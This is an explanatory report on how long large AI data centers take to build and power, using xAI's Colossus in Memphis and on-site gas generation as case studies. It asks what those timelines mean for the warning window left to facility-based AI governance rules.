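# Rapid AI data center construction and the warning time it leaves for AI rules

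## What building an AI data center involves and why its length matters for AI rules

Some proposed AI laws and treaties would forbid or license large clusters of AI chips. Whether such a rule could work depends partly on how much warning others would get before a company or government started running a forbidden cluster. The usual estimate has been years, because a large data center takes that long to plan, connect and build, but since 2024 a few builders have brought very large ones into use within months.

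A *facility-based rule* applies to a data center because of its size, power or chips, whatever model its owner trains there. The *lead time* of a data center runs from the decision to build to operation, including the time for land, permits and equipment orders. The *build time* is the part of the lead time from the first groundwork, or the first conversion work in an existing building, to the first chips in operation. The *warning window* is the time from learning that someone is building a forbidden facility to the completion of the forbidden activity there. It can open before the groundwork, if somebody spots a permit application, or long after it, if nobody is looking. It also stays open after the chips start, since training a leading model can take months of continuous operation, as Newkirk, Gerber and colleagues (2026) point out in *Speed-to-Power Dominates Energy Costs for AI Data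 Centers*.

### Size and power

*What you need to know about AI data centers*, by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks such sites through satellite images and permits, defines an AI data center as a group of buildings "stuffed with computers to train and run AI systems". Graphics processors, or GPUs, do most of the computing and sit close together in cabinets called racks. A standard rack from the chipmaker Nvidia holds 72 GPUs, stands a little over two meters tall and draws more than 100 kilowatts, about as much as 100 American homes. Racks in other kinds of data center commonly draw a tenth of that. Air cannot carry off so much heat, so a liquid runs through metal plates on the chips and passes the heat to water. Chillers or cooling towers then release it outside the building.

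The industry measures these sites by electric power. A megawatt (MW) is a million watts, and a gigawatt (GW) is a thousand megawatts, roughly the average consumption of the city of Seattle. *IT power* is what the computing equipment uses, and *facility power* also includes cooling and electrical losses. When it has no better evidence about a site, Epoch AI's *Methodology* estimates facility power by multiplying IT power by 1.2 for the largest cloud companies and by 1.4 for everyone else. The distinction matters when reading an announcement, because a site with 300 MW of facility power has about 250 MW of IT power at the first ratio and about 214 MW at the second.

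Computing capacity is measured in *H100-equivalents*. One H100-equivalent is the peak performance of one Nvidia H100 GPU, which Epoch AI takes as about two quadrillion low-precision (8-bit) operations a second. Dividing each site's total performance by that number makes sites with different chips comparable.

A data center with 100,000 H100s needs about 130 MW of power, according to Newkirk and colleagues. A server with eight H100s draws at most 8.5 kW, so 12,500 servers draw up to 106 MW. The power system must also cover cooling in all but the worst 1 percent of hours, plus a 5 percent margin, which brings the design load to 131 MW. This estimate is at the low end. SemiAnalysis, a chip-industry research firm, puts the IT equipment alone at about 150 MW because it allows 1,275 watts per GPU, compared with about 1,060 for Newkirk and colleagues, and then adds storage and network equipment.

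The conversion doesn't carry over to newer chips either. Since mid-2024, the record for IT power at a single site has doubled every ten months, and the record for computing capacity every seven, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. Each megawatt now provides more computing than it did, so a legal limit in megawatts becomes looser every year unless someone revises it.

### The stages of a build

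Developers start by choosing a site, mostly based on where they can get electricity. They can build far from users because distance adds little delay. Epoch AI calculates that a signal travels from Texas to Tokyo in about 50 milliseconds, while a model takes around ten seconds to write a thousand words. Giga Energy, which makes power equipment, tells its customers that planning and feasibility work takes three to six months.

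The next steps are design, which takes 6 to 12 months, and permitting, which takes 6 to 18. In the United States, a developer typically needs building, water and air quality permits. The air permit is needed because the backup generators burn diesel, and gas turbines on the site need one too. The law firm Troutman Pepper Locke (2026) warns clients that air permits alone can take months to years, depending on the category and the place.

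Meanwhile the developer applies to the local utility for power. The utility's engineers study whether the existing lines and substations can carry the new load. Once the utility and the developer agree on a plan, the utility orders transformers and builds whatever is missing. In *How Long Does It Take to Power a Data Center?*, the journalist Lori Lovely (2026) counts all of this in the *time to power*, the time until a site has enough electricity to run its chips.

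Then crews build the shell, which includes the foundations, steel frame, roof and cladding. This takes 18 to 24 months in most American markets, according to Lovely. The cooling and electrical equipment has to arrive around the same time. Major components take 25 to 55 weeks to deliver, according to Building Design + Construction's *What really drives data center construction*, and one missed delivery can delay the final tests by six months. Large transformers take longer, at two to four years from most manufacturers.

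*Fit-out* is the installation of racks, cooling, power distribution and networking inside the finished building. Epoch AI assumes 150 days between a finished roof and first operation, and longer if its analysts see no cooling or power equipment in place when the roof is finished. The last stage is testing, which the industry calls commissioning and which includes trials of the grid connection. A fault at this stage can still delay the whole project.

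Many of these steps can overlap. Giga Energy estimates 18 to 30 months for a whole project, but its separate estimates for planning, design, permits and construction (12 to 24 months for construction alone) add up to 27 to 60 months, so some of the work has to overlap. Permit reviews run alongside design. Developers can apply for power on the first day, and some order materials up to 24 months ahead, according to research by the property firm JLL reported in Facilities Management Advisor. On a campus of several buildings, the first can be running while crews are still pouring concrete for the last. Other steps have a fixed order. Crews can't install racks until the building has a roof, and they can't test the cluster until it has power.

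### The critical path

The chain of dependent tasks that sets the shortest possible duration of a project is its *critical path*. An invented example shows how it behaves. Suppose that a developer decides in month 0 to build a cluster, and that the work looks like this:

| Task | Months | Can start |
|---|---|---|
| Permits | 6 | at once |
| Delivery of cooling and electrical equipment | 15 | at once |
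| Grid connection | 48 | at once |
| Building shell | 12 | once the permits are in hand |
| Fit-out | 5 | once the shell stands and the equipment is there |
| Testing | 2 | once the fit-out is complete and the power is on |

The shell is ready in month 18 and the fit-out in month 23, but grid power doesn't arrive until month 48. The chips start running in month 50.

Now the developer brings in gas turbines that can power the site from month 10. This takes 38 months off the power task but only 25 months off the project, which now ends in month 25, because the building has become the slowest chain of tasks. The developer then buys an empty factory and skips the 12 months of shell work. This saves only three more months because the equipment still does not arrive until month 15, so the fit-out ends in month 20 and the chips run in month 22. Any further saving has to come from equipment delivery,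 fit-out or testing.

The same example shows how build time can become a much smaller share of lead time. In the first version, groundwork begins in month 6, so the build time is 44 months out of a lead time of 50. In the last version, the developer could leave the factory untouched until the equipment arrives in month 15 and install the turbines during the fit-out. The build time would then be seven months out of 22. Someone watching only the site would lose most of the notice, while someone who knew about the equipment orders would lose much less.

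### Conventional durations

An industry rule of thumb is that a data center takes 18 to 30 months "from concept to commissioning". Giga Energy gives this range for projects "done the traditional way". The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* uses the same range as a benchmark for a 100 MW data center in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates. The data center's builder announced in October 2024 that the work would take 15 months. Six months later, the company gave December 2026 as the date for the first phase alone, about 26 months after the announcement and well within the conventional range.

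Other published figures do not quite fit with this one. *From Grid to Chip* (Song, Kong and colleagues, 2026), a review by power engineers at Aalborg University, puts typical construction time at 18 to 36 months, while Lovely's 18 to 24 months covers the shell alone. These estimates start and stop at different points in the process, and none is a careful measurement. By JLL's count, more than half of projects in 2025 ran at least three months late. But industry averages are a poor guide to the best-funded builders, and Epoch AI describes the largest AI sites as going from empty land to operation in under two years.

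Connecting a large data center to the grid can take much longer than constructing the building. Song and colleagues give 5 to 10 years for grid work and 18 to 36 months for the building. JLL's *Data center sector enters hyperdrive as Texas prepares to dethrone Virginia* (2026) gives an average wait for a connection of four years or longer, while Lovely puts the wait in 2022 at 12 to 18 months. The time also varies widely by location. Song and colleagues put the time from planning to connection at ten years in Amsterdam and Tokyo, seven in Virginia, two and a half in Dallas and two in Mumbai.

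Connecting a data center to the grid is slow partly because lines and transformers take longer to build than data centers do, and partly for administrative reasons. The US Department of Energy counts anything above 20 MW as a "large load" (Majkut, Garcia and Gilchrist, *Large Load Reform*), and a cluster of 100,000 H100s draws more than six times that. A request to connect a large load joins the *interconnection queue*, the waiting list of projects whose connection the grid operator is studying. Operators traditionally served the queue in order of arrival, which gave developers a reason to apply early and often for sites they might never build. In April 2026, the queue of large customers in Texas stood at about 410 GW, more than ten times all the data center capacity that JLL counts as active in North America. *Speed to Power* (Kahrl and Frick, 2026), a survey from Lawrence Berkeley National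 Laboratory, lists speculative requests among the causes of delay, along with poor coordination between grid planning and connection studies, lack of capacity, and disputes over who pays.

These waits are useful for a rule on AI facilities only if builders cannot avoid them. In the United States, developers short of grid power are already turning to gas-fired plants on their own sites, according to the International Energy Agency's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*.

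### Why rules aim at facilities

A facility-based rule sets a threshold in chips, computing capacity or power, and subjects every data center above it to some form of control, such as a license, regular inspection or a ban. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements that would govern AI through its hardware. Where a proposal sets such a limit, the paper calls it a compute threshold, meaning the amount of computing above which a violation becomes possible. A rule might express it as total operations or as operations per second. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) sets out the steps for verifying a ban on large training runs. Inspectors would first locate the chips, then exclude sites too small to matter, and then use visits, records and technical measurements to check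 that the remaining sites were not training anything too large. Under a threshold of 100,000 H100-equivalents, a cluster of that size would be covered whether its owner was training a new model or renting out the chips by the hour.

Data centers are an attractive target for AI rules because they are large and stay in one place, whereas anyone with a copy of a model can quickly make another out of sight. *Computing power* in this literature means the chips and the buildings around them, and *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) gives four reasons for concentrating on large sites: they are easier to detect, more expensive, less common, and more likely to host the largest training runs. Construction time adds a further reason, because detection is of little use unless there is time left to act on it. If a data center takes two years to build, inspectors who notice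 it halfway through still have a year to ask questions, demand access or apply pressure before any chips run. A rule on software leaves no similar period, since a banned model may already exist in a thousand places by the time anyone finds the first copy.

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) grants that officials can get hold of hardware much more easily than software, but warns that hardware controls tend to spread. American export rules began with a narrow range of products for China and within about two years covered large data centers around the world. Scher and Thiergart favor tracking the chips themselves over hunting for secret data centers, partly because a developer could split one training run among many small sites. The argument that slow construction gives warning also depends on builders staying slow. In 2024 the AI company xAI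 reportedly built its first large cluster in 122 days, though its contractors had been talking of two years.

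## Colossus: 100,000 chips running in 122 days

xAI, which Elon Musk founded in 2023, calls this cluster Colossus. It fills a former Electrolux appliance factory in southwest Memphis, Tennessee. xAI trained its Grok 3 model there, and in May 2026 the AI developer Anthropic signed up for all of its capacity, according to Epoch AI's *Colossus 1*. The 122 days measure the conversion of a vacant factory by a company that already had a building and a supply of chips. That makes them closer to a fit-out time than to the two years that contractors quoted for a new data center.

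### Who bought the factory, and when

In December 2023, a Milwaukee property firm that renovates old factories bought the former Electrolux plant that would house Colossus. Some accounts of the project wrongly name xAI as the buyer. Phoenix Investors (2023), the firm that bought it, announced the deal on December 27 and offered the building for lease to a new manufacturer. Surrett (2023) had reported the sale in the local press a day earlier, in *Former Electrolux plant bought by Milwaukee group*. xAI came later, as a tenant, according to Lockwood, a researcher who keeps public notes on large computing clusters.

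Phoenix was advertising the building to any tenant, and the first work that Epoch AI records is a new road on April 24, 2024. xAI probably took the lease at some point in the four months between the advertising and the road work. *The Factory That Changed Everything* (2026), a newsletter article, instead treats Phoenix as a mere holding company and describes xAI as building for six months before the public heard of it.

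So the lead time at this site was at most about eight months, even if xAI was interested in the factory from the day Phoenix announced the purchase. The funding and the chips go back further. xAI closed a $6 billion funding round in May 2024. *Elon Musk's just fired up Colossus* (Hetzner, 2024) reported that xAI used AI chips that had already reached Tesla, Musk's car company. Part of the usual wait for equipment had therefore passed before the 122 days began, while the chips were on order for Tesla.

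### What the 122 days cover

Musk posted on September 2, 2024 that his team had brought a cluster of 100,000 H100s online "this weekend", and that the job had taken 122 days from start to finish. Counting back from that weekend gives a start on May 1 or 2. xAI's *Our gigafactory of compute* also puts the groundbreaking in May. The investment firm BOND counts back from August 30, when the first job ran across all four data halls, and gets April 30. Including the date based on Epoch AI's road, all the candidate start dates fall within nine days of each other, so the start is fairly secure. The 122 days begin with conversion work on the site and exclude the search for a building, the lease and the equipment orders.

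The public learned of the project about five weeks into the work. The Greater Memphis Chamber, a business association, announced it on June 5, and one city councilwoman first heard of it on that evening's television news, as Michigan Public (2024) reported. Crews had been working at the site for weeks by then, although Hetzner writes that xAI selected it only in June. The announcement came 47 days before Musk first claimed that training had started and 89 days before his post about the full cluster.

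The end date is much less certain. On July 22 Musk congratulated his team on starting to train at "~4:20am local time" with 100,000 chips, in a post that Tom's Hardware (2024) reproduced. Data Center Dynamics (2024) doubted the claim because debugging a new cluster takes time, and noted that 4:20 is a running joke of Musk's. It also cited a SemiAnalysis estimate that xAI had about 32,000 chips at that point. The Greater Memphis Chamber's *xAI Marks Its Spot in Memphis* gives August 8 as the date the computer went live, "just 122 days after the announcement", but that is only 64 days after the Chamber's own press conference. Epoch AI estimates 25,000 H100s by August 11 and 100,000 by September 2.

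Two people who knew about xAI's chip order and the site's power supply disputed the September figure that week, telling reporters that fewer than half the chips were running, mainly for lack of power or networking equipment. The later evidence for the full 100,000 is better, though none of it is independent. On October 28, NVIDIA (2024), which sold xAI the chips, described the 100,000-chip system as built and in use. Kennedy (2024), in *Inside the 100K GPU xAI Colossus Cluster*, found all four halls of 25,000 chips running, but the server maker Supermicro sponsored his tour and Musk's team approved it. A cautious reading is that tens of thousands of chips were running after 122 days and all 100,000 within about six months.

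Colossus therefore took less than 122 days to build. It took 82 days if work started on May 1 and Musk's date of July 22 is right, or 109 days by Epoch AI's dates of April 24 and August 11.

NVIDIA says 19 days passed between the first rack rolling onto the floor and the start of training, which would put the first rack at July 3 if training did begin on July 22. Data Center Frontier's *The Colossus Supercomputer* instead gives 19 days as the time it took to set up the whole cluster and compares that with a normal four years for a data center, although the 19 days cover only the last stage of the project and the four years cover an entire one.

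xAI also reports that it doubled the cluster to 200,000 chips in another 92 days, and this is harder to place on a calendar. Added to the 122 days it gives 214, and an end around December 1, 2024, which is roughly what BOND assumes. Yet xAI's own timeline runs 276 days from groundbreaking to 200,000 chips in February 2025, and Epoch AI uses February 17. If the 92 days ended then, they began in mid-November, by which time NVIDIA had already described the expansion as under way. From Musk's September post to Epoch AI's date, the doubling took about five and a half months.

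### How many chips the power could run

Power demand is a separate check on these claims. xAI asked for 150 MW to run the first 100,000 chips, or 1.5 kilowatts per chip. That is slightly more than the design load of 1.3 kilowatts that Newkirk and colleagues calculate. The request is still probably too low for this site, since Epoch AI puts the IT power alone at 139 MW.

Memphis Light, Gas and Water (MLGW), the city's public utility, buys its electricity from the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a federal power company. The factory had a substation next door with a capacity of 8 MW, according to MLGW, although *How xAI turned a factory shell into an AI 'Colossus'* (Buntz, 2025) gives the initial supply as 15 MW. In July 2024 MLGW's chief executive told city council members that the utility would raise the substation's capacity to 50 MW by August 1, at a cost of $760,000, the local television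 station WREG reported.

Increasing the supply from 50 to 150 MW was harder. MLGW's *xAi Project Quick Facts* lists four conditions: approval from TVA's board, a promise by xAI to use less power when the grid was short of it, $1.7 million of work on a transmission line, and a new substation. The board voted in favor on November 7, 2024, according to *The Factory That Changed Everything*. In December MLGW was still working to meet the original request, Fortune (2025) reported. By May 5, 2025 the site was receiving the full 150 MW, 8 MW from the old substation and 142 MW from the new one, according to MLGW (2025).

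At 1.5 kilowatts per chip, the grid supply compares with the reported chips like this:

| Date | Grid supply (MW) | Chips it could run | Chips reported | Shortfall (MW) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 22, 2024 | 8 | 5,300 | 32,000 | 40 |
| August 11, 2024 | up to 50 | up to 33,000 | 25,000 | 0 or more |
| September 2, 2024 | up to 50 | up to 33,000 | 100,000 | at least 100 |
| February 17, 2025 | up to 150 | up to 100,000 | 200,000 | at least 150 |
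| May 5, 2025 | 150 | 100,000 | 200,000 | 150 |

The 50 MW is an upper limit, because MLGW's figures for May 2025 show the old substation back at 8 MW, and it is unclear whether it ever carried more.

Gas-fired generators on the site had to cover the shortfall. Lockwood records at least one 16 MW machine there in 2024. Seven of that size at full output would have supplied the missing 100 MW in September. MLGW has no authority over generators on a customer's land, so its statements don't establish how many xAI had running that weekend. The grid alone could have supported at most a third of the cluster. Nobody outside xAI has counted the generators for that date, so it is unclear whether the other two thirds ran.

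The next 150 MW from the grid took longer. *The Factory That Changed Everything* reports that MLGW expected to deliver it by December 2025 and that TVA's board approved it on February 12, 2026, 21 months after the conversion work began, although xAI made this request later than the first one. The grid expansion roughly matched the schedule that contractors had quoted for the whole project, and xAI ran its chips in the meantime. Even 300 MW is less than the 340 MW of IT power that Epoch AI now estimates for the site.

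### How xAI saved the time

According to Buntz, the quotes of 18 to 24 months that xAI turned down were for new construction. Much of the difference between those quotes and xAI's four months therefore comes from xAI doing a smaller job.

The factory dates from 2013 and has 785,000 square feet of floor, ceilings up to 40 feet high, full air conditioning, a fire suppression system, a cooling tower and heavy electrical feeds. A 20-inch water main and a 16-inch gas main already served the area, and xAI paid for an 8-inch connection to get more gas. The gas main was as important as the building, because without it the generators would have had little fuel. xAI did not have to build a shell, so the remaining work was mostly fit-out, which took 82 to 109 days against the 150 that Epoch AI assumes. Fit-out is the only stage that allows a like-for-like comparison, and xAI completed it six to ten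 weeks faster than usual.

The racks saved some of those weeks. Each holds 64 chips in eight liquid-cooled servers, with its own pumps and heat exchanger at the bottom. A second heat exchanger in the rear door works like a car radiator, cooling the air leaving the servers. The rack adds almost no heat to the room, so xAI didn't have to install large air handlers, Kennedy explains. The building had to supply little more than power, network cables and pipes of cool water, which an old factory can do about as well as a purpose-built hall.

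Stages of the work also overlapped. The four halls could start one after another, and during construction Kennedy saw crews hauling heavy power cables into place and racks coming online. Dell and Supermicro each supplied about half of the roughly 1,560 racks. If the first rack arrived on July 3 and the last was working by August 30, crews brought in an average of 27 a day. Each server has nine high-speed network links, for a total of more than 112,000 connections, and crews had to cut each fiber to length and label it. Testing ran alongside installation and into the night. Buntz describes mismatched firmware, tangled cabling and engineers unplugging cables to find which ones were causing faults. Musk recalled one such session at 4:20 in the morning.

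xAI rented generators and cooling equipment because it could not get permanent equipment delivered in time. According to Buntz, it leased a quarter of all the mobile cooling capacity in the United States. It has since replaced some of the early equipment with permanent systems, which meant doing part of the cooling work twice. In September 2025, Epoch AI saw air-cooled chillers leaving the site and large cooling towers going up. It estimates that the site's computing capacity fell from 276,000 to 209,000 H100-equivalents until the changeover was further along. By February 2026, none of those chillers was still in use.

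xAI also chose to build the new substation itself, as MLGW (2024) explained in a letter to TVA, with the utility taking over its portion on completion. *The Factory That Changed Everything* puts the construction time at 97 days and the cost at $24 million, compared with 12 to 18 months if MLGW had built it. I would not lean on the 97 days. The article gives the same figure for the next substation, which was already under construction on May 5, 2025, according to MLGW, and where Epoch AI still saw building work on October 19. In any case the substation saved none of the 122 days, because the cluster was running months before TVA's board approved the power that the substation was there to deliver. It shortened the time that xAI spent relying on generators.

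During training, thousands of chips calculate at the same moment, then pause while the system combines their results, so the site's power draw jumps and drops within milliseconds. These swings put enough stress on the power supply that xAI's engineers placed Megapacks, Tesla's container-sized batteries, between the supply and the servers to smooth out the draw. Energy Central's *Massive xAI Colossus supercomputer is now connected to new substation in Tennessee!* reports that the batteries have a capacity of 150 MW and also serve as backup during outages and peak demand. This backup use fits xAI's agreement with TVA, which requires the company to cut its draw from the grid when demand is high. A customer with its own batteries and generators can do so without stopping its chips.

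### What another builder could copy

xAI itself has come close to repeating the feat. Its second Memphis site, also a converted building, had 200 MW running after six months, compared with about 15 months for large clusters by other builders, according to Bisnow's *Musk's xAI Building Massive Memphis Data Center Hub At Record Speed*. That shows the method was no fluke, but it is the same company in the same city.

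Anyone with the money can copy the technical parts of the method. Standard racks, staged halls, overlapping crews and batteries are not secret, and Data Center Frontier's *xAI's AI Factories* describes the combination of an industrial shell and standardized racks as a template for what followed. Paying for grid equipment is also easy to justify, because the substation and line work cost about $26 million on the figures above, half a percent of the $5.3 billion Epoch AI estimates for the first 100,000 chips.

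Buildings are plentiful, although good ones may not be. Phoenix Investors alone had stakes in about 75 million square feet of industrial property in 29 states, enough for 95 factories of this size. Its managing director said "nothing else in the country compares to" the Memphis plant, though a landlord has an interest in saying so. The site was unusual mainly for its utilities, not its building. Its gas and water mains had spare capacity, and MLGW's study found that only one transmission line needed an upgrade. A 1.1 GW gas-fired power plant stands across the street. One public utility handles electricity, gas and water, and by law it cannot refuse service that a customer can reasonably demand. Where the grid needs new lines, a builder could copy everything else and still have to run on generators for years.

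Rented cooling does not scale in the same way. If xAI really took a quarter of the national stock for one site, three more such projects at the same time would have used up the rest. Suppliers can add to the stock, but later builders would have to wait. Chips would also limit imitators. Few companies can borrow tens of thousands of the world's most sought-after processors from a sister company, and $5.3 billion was most of what xAI had just raised.

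In May 2025, MLGW described xAI's application for a turbine permit as still pending, eight months after Musk declared the full cluster online. By then, environmental groups were accusing the company of running turbines illegally. A company with more to lose from a lawsuit, or with lenders who require permits before releasing money, would probably have waited for the permit. A government building a cluster for its own use could exempt itself from the permit requirement.

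## Generating power on site instead of waiting for the grid

xAI could have run at most a third of Colossus in September 2024 without its own generators. Other developers have since installed generators for the same reason. A grid connection for a large site can take most of a decade, while a trailer-mounted turbine can produce power within weeks. Power that a data center makes for its own use is *on-site generation*. The industry also calls it behind-the-meter power, because the generators are on the customer's side of the utility's meter. A site may rely on it entirely, combine it with the grid, or use it only until the grid connection is ready.

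### Why a grid connection takes years

Supply and demand on a power grid have to match almost exactly at every second, and a mismatch can black out millions of people. A utility's engineers therefore study every large request from a developer before the utility agrees to supply the power. According to *How AI Labs Are Solving the Power Crisis*, a SemiAnalysis report (Pandey, Eliahou Ontiveros and Patel, 2025), the grid in some places changes so quickly that a study is out of date before the engineers finish it.

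The equipment the study calls for often arrives late. *US Grid Constraints* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Orejas and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical case in which a utility promises 500 MW for 2027, then postpones it to 2029 because the transformers and high-voltage breakers won't arrive sooner. The utility often pays no penalty for the delay, although the developer may already have put up large deposits.

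A finished grid connection doesn't help if the region has too few power plants. Planners calculate the room for new customers by subtracting the highest expected demand and a reserve for breakdowns from the capacity they can count on. PJM, which runs the grid in much of the eastern United States, secured about 134 GW for 2027/28, which left it 6.5 GW short of its reserve target. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues expect the whole country to run out of room by 2027. A new gas plant for the grid takes at least four years because manufacturers now need three to four years to deliver a gas turbine or its transformer, up from about 18 months.

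Many requests in the queue for grid connections are speculative, which adds to the delay. By mid-2024 AEP Ohio, a utility in one of the busiest data center regions, had requests for 35 GW, and applicants did not control the land for 68 percent of that capacity. In Texas, developers were requesting tens of gigawatts a month in 2025, while approvals over a full year totaled barely more than 1 GW.

Data centers can wait up to seven years for a grid connection, according to *Bypassing the Grid* (February 2026) by Cleanview, a research firm that tracks data centers through permits and satellite images. Newsroom America's *Data center developers plan more than 100 off-grid gas plants* (2026) gives a decade as the extreme. The wait is far shorter in some places, such as Dallas.

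### The equipment that replaces the grid

A gas turbine compresses air, burns gas in it and uses the hot exhaust to spin a generator. A *combined-cycle* plant also uses the exhaust to boil water for a steam turbine, which yields 50 to 80 percent more electricity from the same fuel. Combined-cycle plants turn more than 60 percent of the fuel's energy into electricity, which implies roughly 33 to 40 percent for a gas turbine alone. Utilities prefer combined-cycle plants for this efficiency, but they are slow to build.

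Data center developers have mostly bought smaller machines. An aircraft-derived turbine is a jet engine on a fixed base with a generator attached. A piston engine works like the one in a car, though the larger models are more than 45 feet long. A fuel cell combines hydrogen from the gas with oxygen from the air across a ceramic layer, which produces electricity, water and carbon dioxide without burning the gas.

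Most of the figures below come from Pandey and colleagues and date from the end of 2025. The fuel cell efficiency is converted from their figure of 6,000 to 7,000 British thermal units (Btu) of gas per kilowatt-hour.

| Equipment | Size of one unit | Delivery | Installation | Efficiency | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trailer-mounted turbine | 16–30 MW | Quick, if a unit is free to rent | Weeks | About 33–40% | Few units to rent |
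| Aircraft-derived turbine | 30–60 MW | 18–36 months | 2–4 weeks | About 33–40% | Full order books; wastes fuel below full load |
| Large turbine, combined cycle | About 400 MW | 3–4 years or more | 24–30 months | Over 60% | Slow, and one failure removes a lot of power |
| Fast-running piston engine | 3–5 MW | 15–24 months | Weeks | Better than a lone turbine at part load | Hundreds of units to maintain |
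| Medium-speed piston engine | 7–20 MW | 15–24 months | Up to 10 months | Better than a lone turbine at part load | Heavy |
| Fuel cell | 0.3 MW | Depends largely on one maker, Bloom Energy | Weeks | About 49–57% | About twice the price per megawatt; cells last 5–6 years |

The turbines that xAI rented for Colossus can be moved on ordinary trucks, and renting them avoided the manufacturers' waiting lists. The company also used 34 truck-mounted piston engines from VoltaGrid, which sells power as a service. At the usual three to five megawatts each, they could have produced 100 to 170 MW. That would have covered the September 2024 shortfall if all the engines were there by then, but Pandey and colleagues don't say when they arrived.

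The rental fleet is limited, and Musk bought a mobile turbine company in July 2026, according to Axios' *Cracks appear in the vision of off-grid AI data centers* (2026). Buying a new turbine takes longer than it did a year ago. By September 2026, turbine makers had no open slots until after 2030, according to *What is So Hard About Behind-The-Meter Power For Datacenters?* (Holbrook, Boswall and Eliahou Ontiveros, 2026). A buyer can pay a premium to take over someone else's place in line and get a turbine within about two years instead of five. In one such deal, the buyer paid 16 percent above the fixed price, or 46 percent with all costs included.

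Other developers have turned to piston engines, which utilities rarely want. OpenAI's campus in Shackelford County, Texas, uses more than 500 of them. Pandey and colleagues observe that the supplier that can promise a good delivery date tends to win the order, whatever the machine's other qualities. A plant for Meta's data centers in Ohio, for example, has 30 turbines and engines of four different models, which probably makes maintenance harder.

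### Spare units and batteries

The American grid has supplied power 99.93 percent of the time over the past decade, so an average customer loses power for about six hours a year. A data center that relies on its own plant can't draw on other plants when a generator fails, and generators also have to stop for maintenance. Operators therefore usually buy enough generators to keep running if one fails unexpectedly while another is being serviced.

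Pandey and colleagues calculate how much generating capacity a developer would need to buy to reliably supply a 200 MW site. With 30 MW turbines, the developer would buy nine. Seven would run at about 95 percent of full output, the eighth would start if one of them failed, and the ninth would be in reserve for maintenance. With 11 MW engines, the developer would buy 26 and run 23 of them at about 80 percent. The total capacity would be 270 MW with turbines or 286 MW with engines.

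Some energy developers doubt that this is enough. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that gas plants are typically down for a third or more of the year, partly for maintenance. If that were true of the nine turbines, at most six would be working on average, and the site needs seven. Small turbines should be more reliable than gas plants in general, since some suppliers replace worn ones, but there have been failures. Axios reported that a small off-grid data center in Virginia lost its turbines for 24 hours in July 2026 and ran on diesel. The much larger Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, which the developer Crusoe built for OpenAI, reportedly went offline for days at a time because of faults in power and cooling equipment.

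Batteries absorb rapid swings in power demand. At Colossus, the power draw swung by 10 to 20 MW several times a second, and Holbrook and colleagues explain that such swings twist turbine shafts and wear them out. Swings also raise pollution, because a modern turbine keeps its emissions low only above about half of its rated output, and a sudden pause in training can push it below that. Liberty Energy, which builds on-site power plants, says that battery capacity averages half of gas capacity across its data center customers.

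A site powered only by batteries and fuel cells might fail to cut off its own short circuits. A breaker trips when a short circuit draws a large surge of current. Turbines and engines supply five to ten times their normal current during a short circuit, but batteries and fuel cells supply at most about twice theirs. Such a site also needs rotating machines, which nobody has yet combined with fuel cells at gigawatt scale.

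AI companies have made on-site generation easier by accepting less reliable power. Many of Meta's AI data centers aim to have power only 99 percent of the time, which allows about 88 hours of outage a year, and have no backup generators. A training run can resume from a saved copy after an interruption, so a builder in a hurry could do without most of the spare generating units.

### Gas, turbines and permits as the new critical path

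On-site generation lets a data center start running without waiting for a grid connection, but it saves time only if the fuel, machines and permits arrive before the connection would have. In the first section's hypothetical project, the developer with turbines from month 10 and an empty factory had its chips running in month 22. If the turbines couldn't run until month 24, power would again be the slowest task and the chips would start in month 26.

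Access to gas depends heavily on location. In Texas, a developer needs approval from only one state agency and can build its own pipeline, although one landowner who refuses access can force a new route. In Louisiana, a 13-mile pipeline is due to take 19 months from the federal application to the first gas. It will supply power plants that serve a Meta campus through the grid. Until a pipeline is ready, a supplier can bring compressed gas by truck.

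On-site power can be badly delayed. Oracle's Project Jupiter in New Mexico, a campus for OpenAI, plans 2.45 GW of on-site power, but its gas pipeline missed its due date of August 15, 2026. The state's top land official had rejected the pipeline in July, and it still had no approved route by the due date. The pipeline company now gives a date of February 2027, while Holbrook and colleagues expect the first gas in April or May 2027 and full power in mid-2028.

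Air permits were as much of an obstacle for the same project. American regulators look at a plant's *potential to emit*, the pollution it would release if it ran at full output all year. A plant with a potential above 250 tons a year of any one pollutant usually goes through a full federal review, with air-quality modeling and public comment. By law, the regulator has up to a year to decide once the application is complete. Areas with bad air have lower limits, such as 25 tons of nitrogen oxides in Dallas and Houston. Even with good pollution controls, a gas plant reaches 250 tons of nitrogen oxides at about 259 MW, so a gigawatt plant would have a potential almost four times that amount.

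A developer can avoid the full review by accepting a cap on operating hours or fuel. Jupiter's developer applied in November 2025 for two separate plants, each just under the limit. One could have emitted 521 tons of nitrogen oxides, and the developer asked for a cap of 248.9. The state's regulator objected that it couldn't enforce a cap so close to the limit, so the developer lowered both caps to 245 tons. After 7,155 public comments, the developer withdrew the applications in April 2026 and redesigned the project around fuel cells, which would emit about 37 tons. In August the state's supreme court halted that permit proceeding as well, and on September 1 it refused to let the proceeding resume.

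Texas can issue permits far more quickly. It approved a 560 MW fuel-cell plant in 26 days for a fee of $900. Thomas (2026) reports in *Scoop* that it also permitted a 7.65 GW gas plant at GW Ranch, a site Amazon has since bought. That permit took less than six months, going by the dates of the documents he links to. But a permit doesn't prove that anyone will build, because a project can hold one without a tenant, financing or a gas contract.

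### Temporary turbines and the case against xAI

xAI avoided most of this waiting by treating its turbines as temporary. Federal rules exempt a portable engine from the usual permits if it stays on a site for less than 12 months. According to Holbrook and colleagues, the exemption works only for piston engines. Any turbine that burns 10 million Btu of gas or more an hour falls under a federal emission standard, as the Environmental Protection Agency confirmed in January 2026. A turbine of about one megawatt burns that much, and xAI's produce 16.

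Shelby County, which includes Memphis, eventually permitted the turbines at the first Colossus site, after the months without a permit described above. For Colossus 2, xAI chose a site in Memphis a few hundred meters from the state border and put the power plant on the other side, in Southaven, Mississippi. Mississippi's own exemption let trailer-mounted turbines run for up to 12 months without an air permit. In March 2026, the state's permit board unanimously approved a permanent 1.2 GW plant with 41 turbines.

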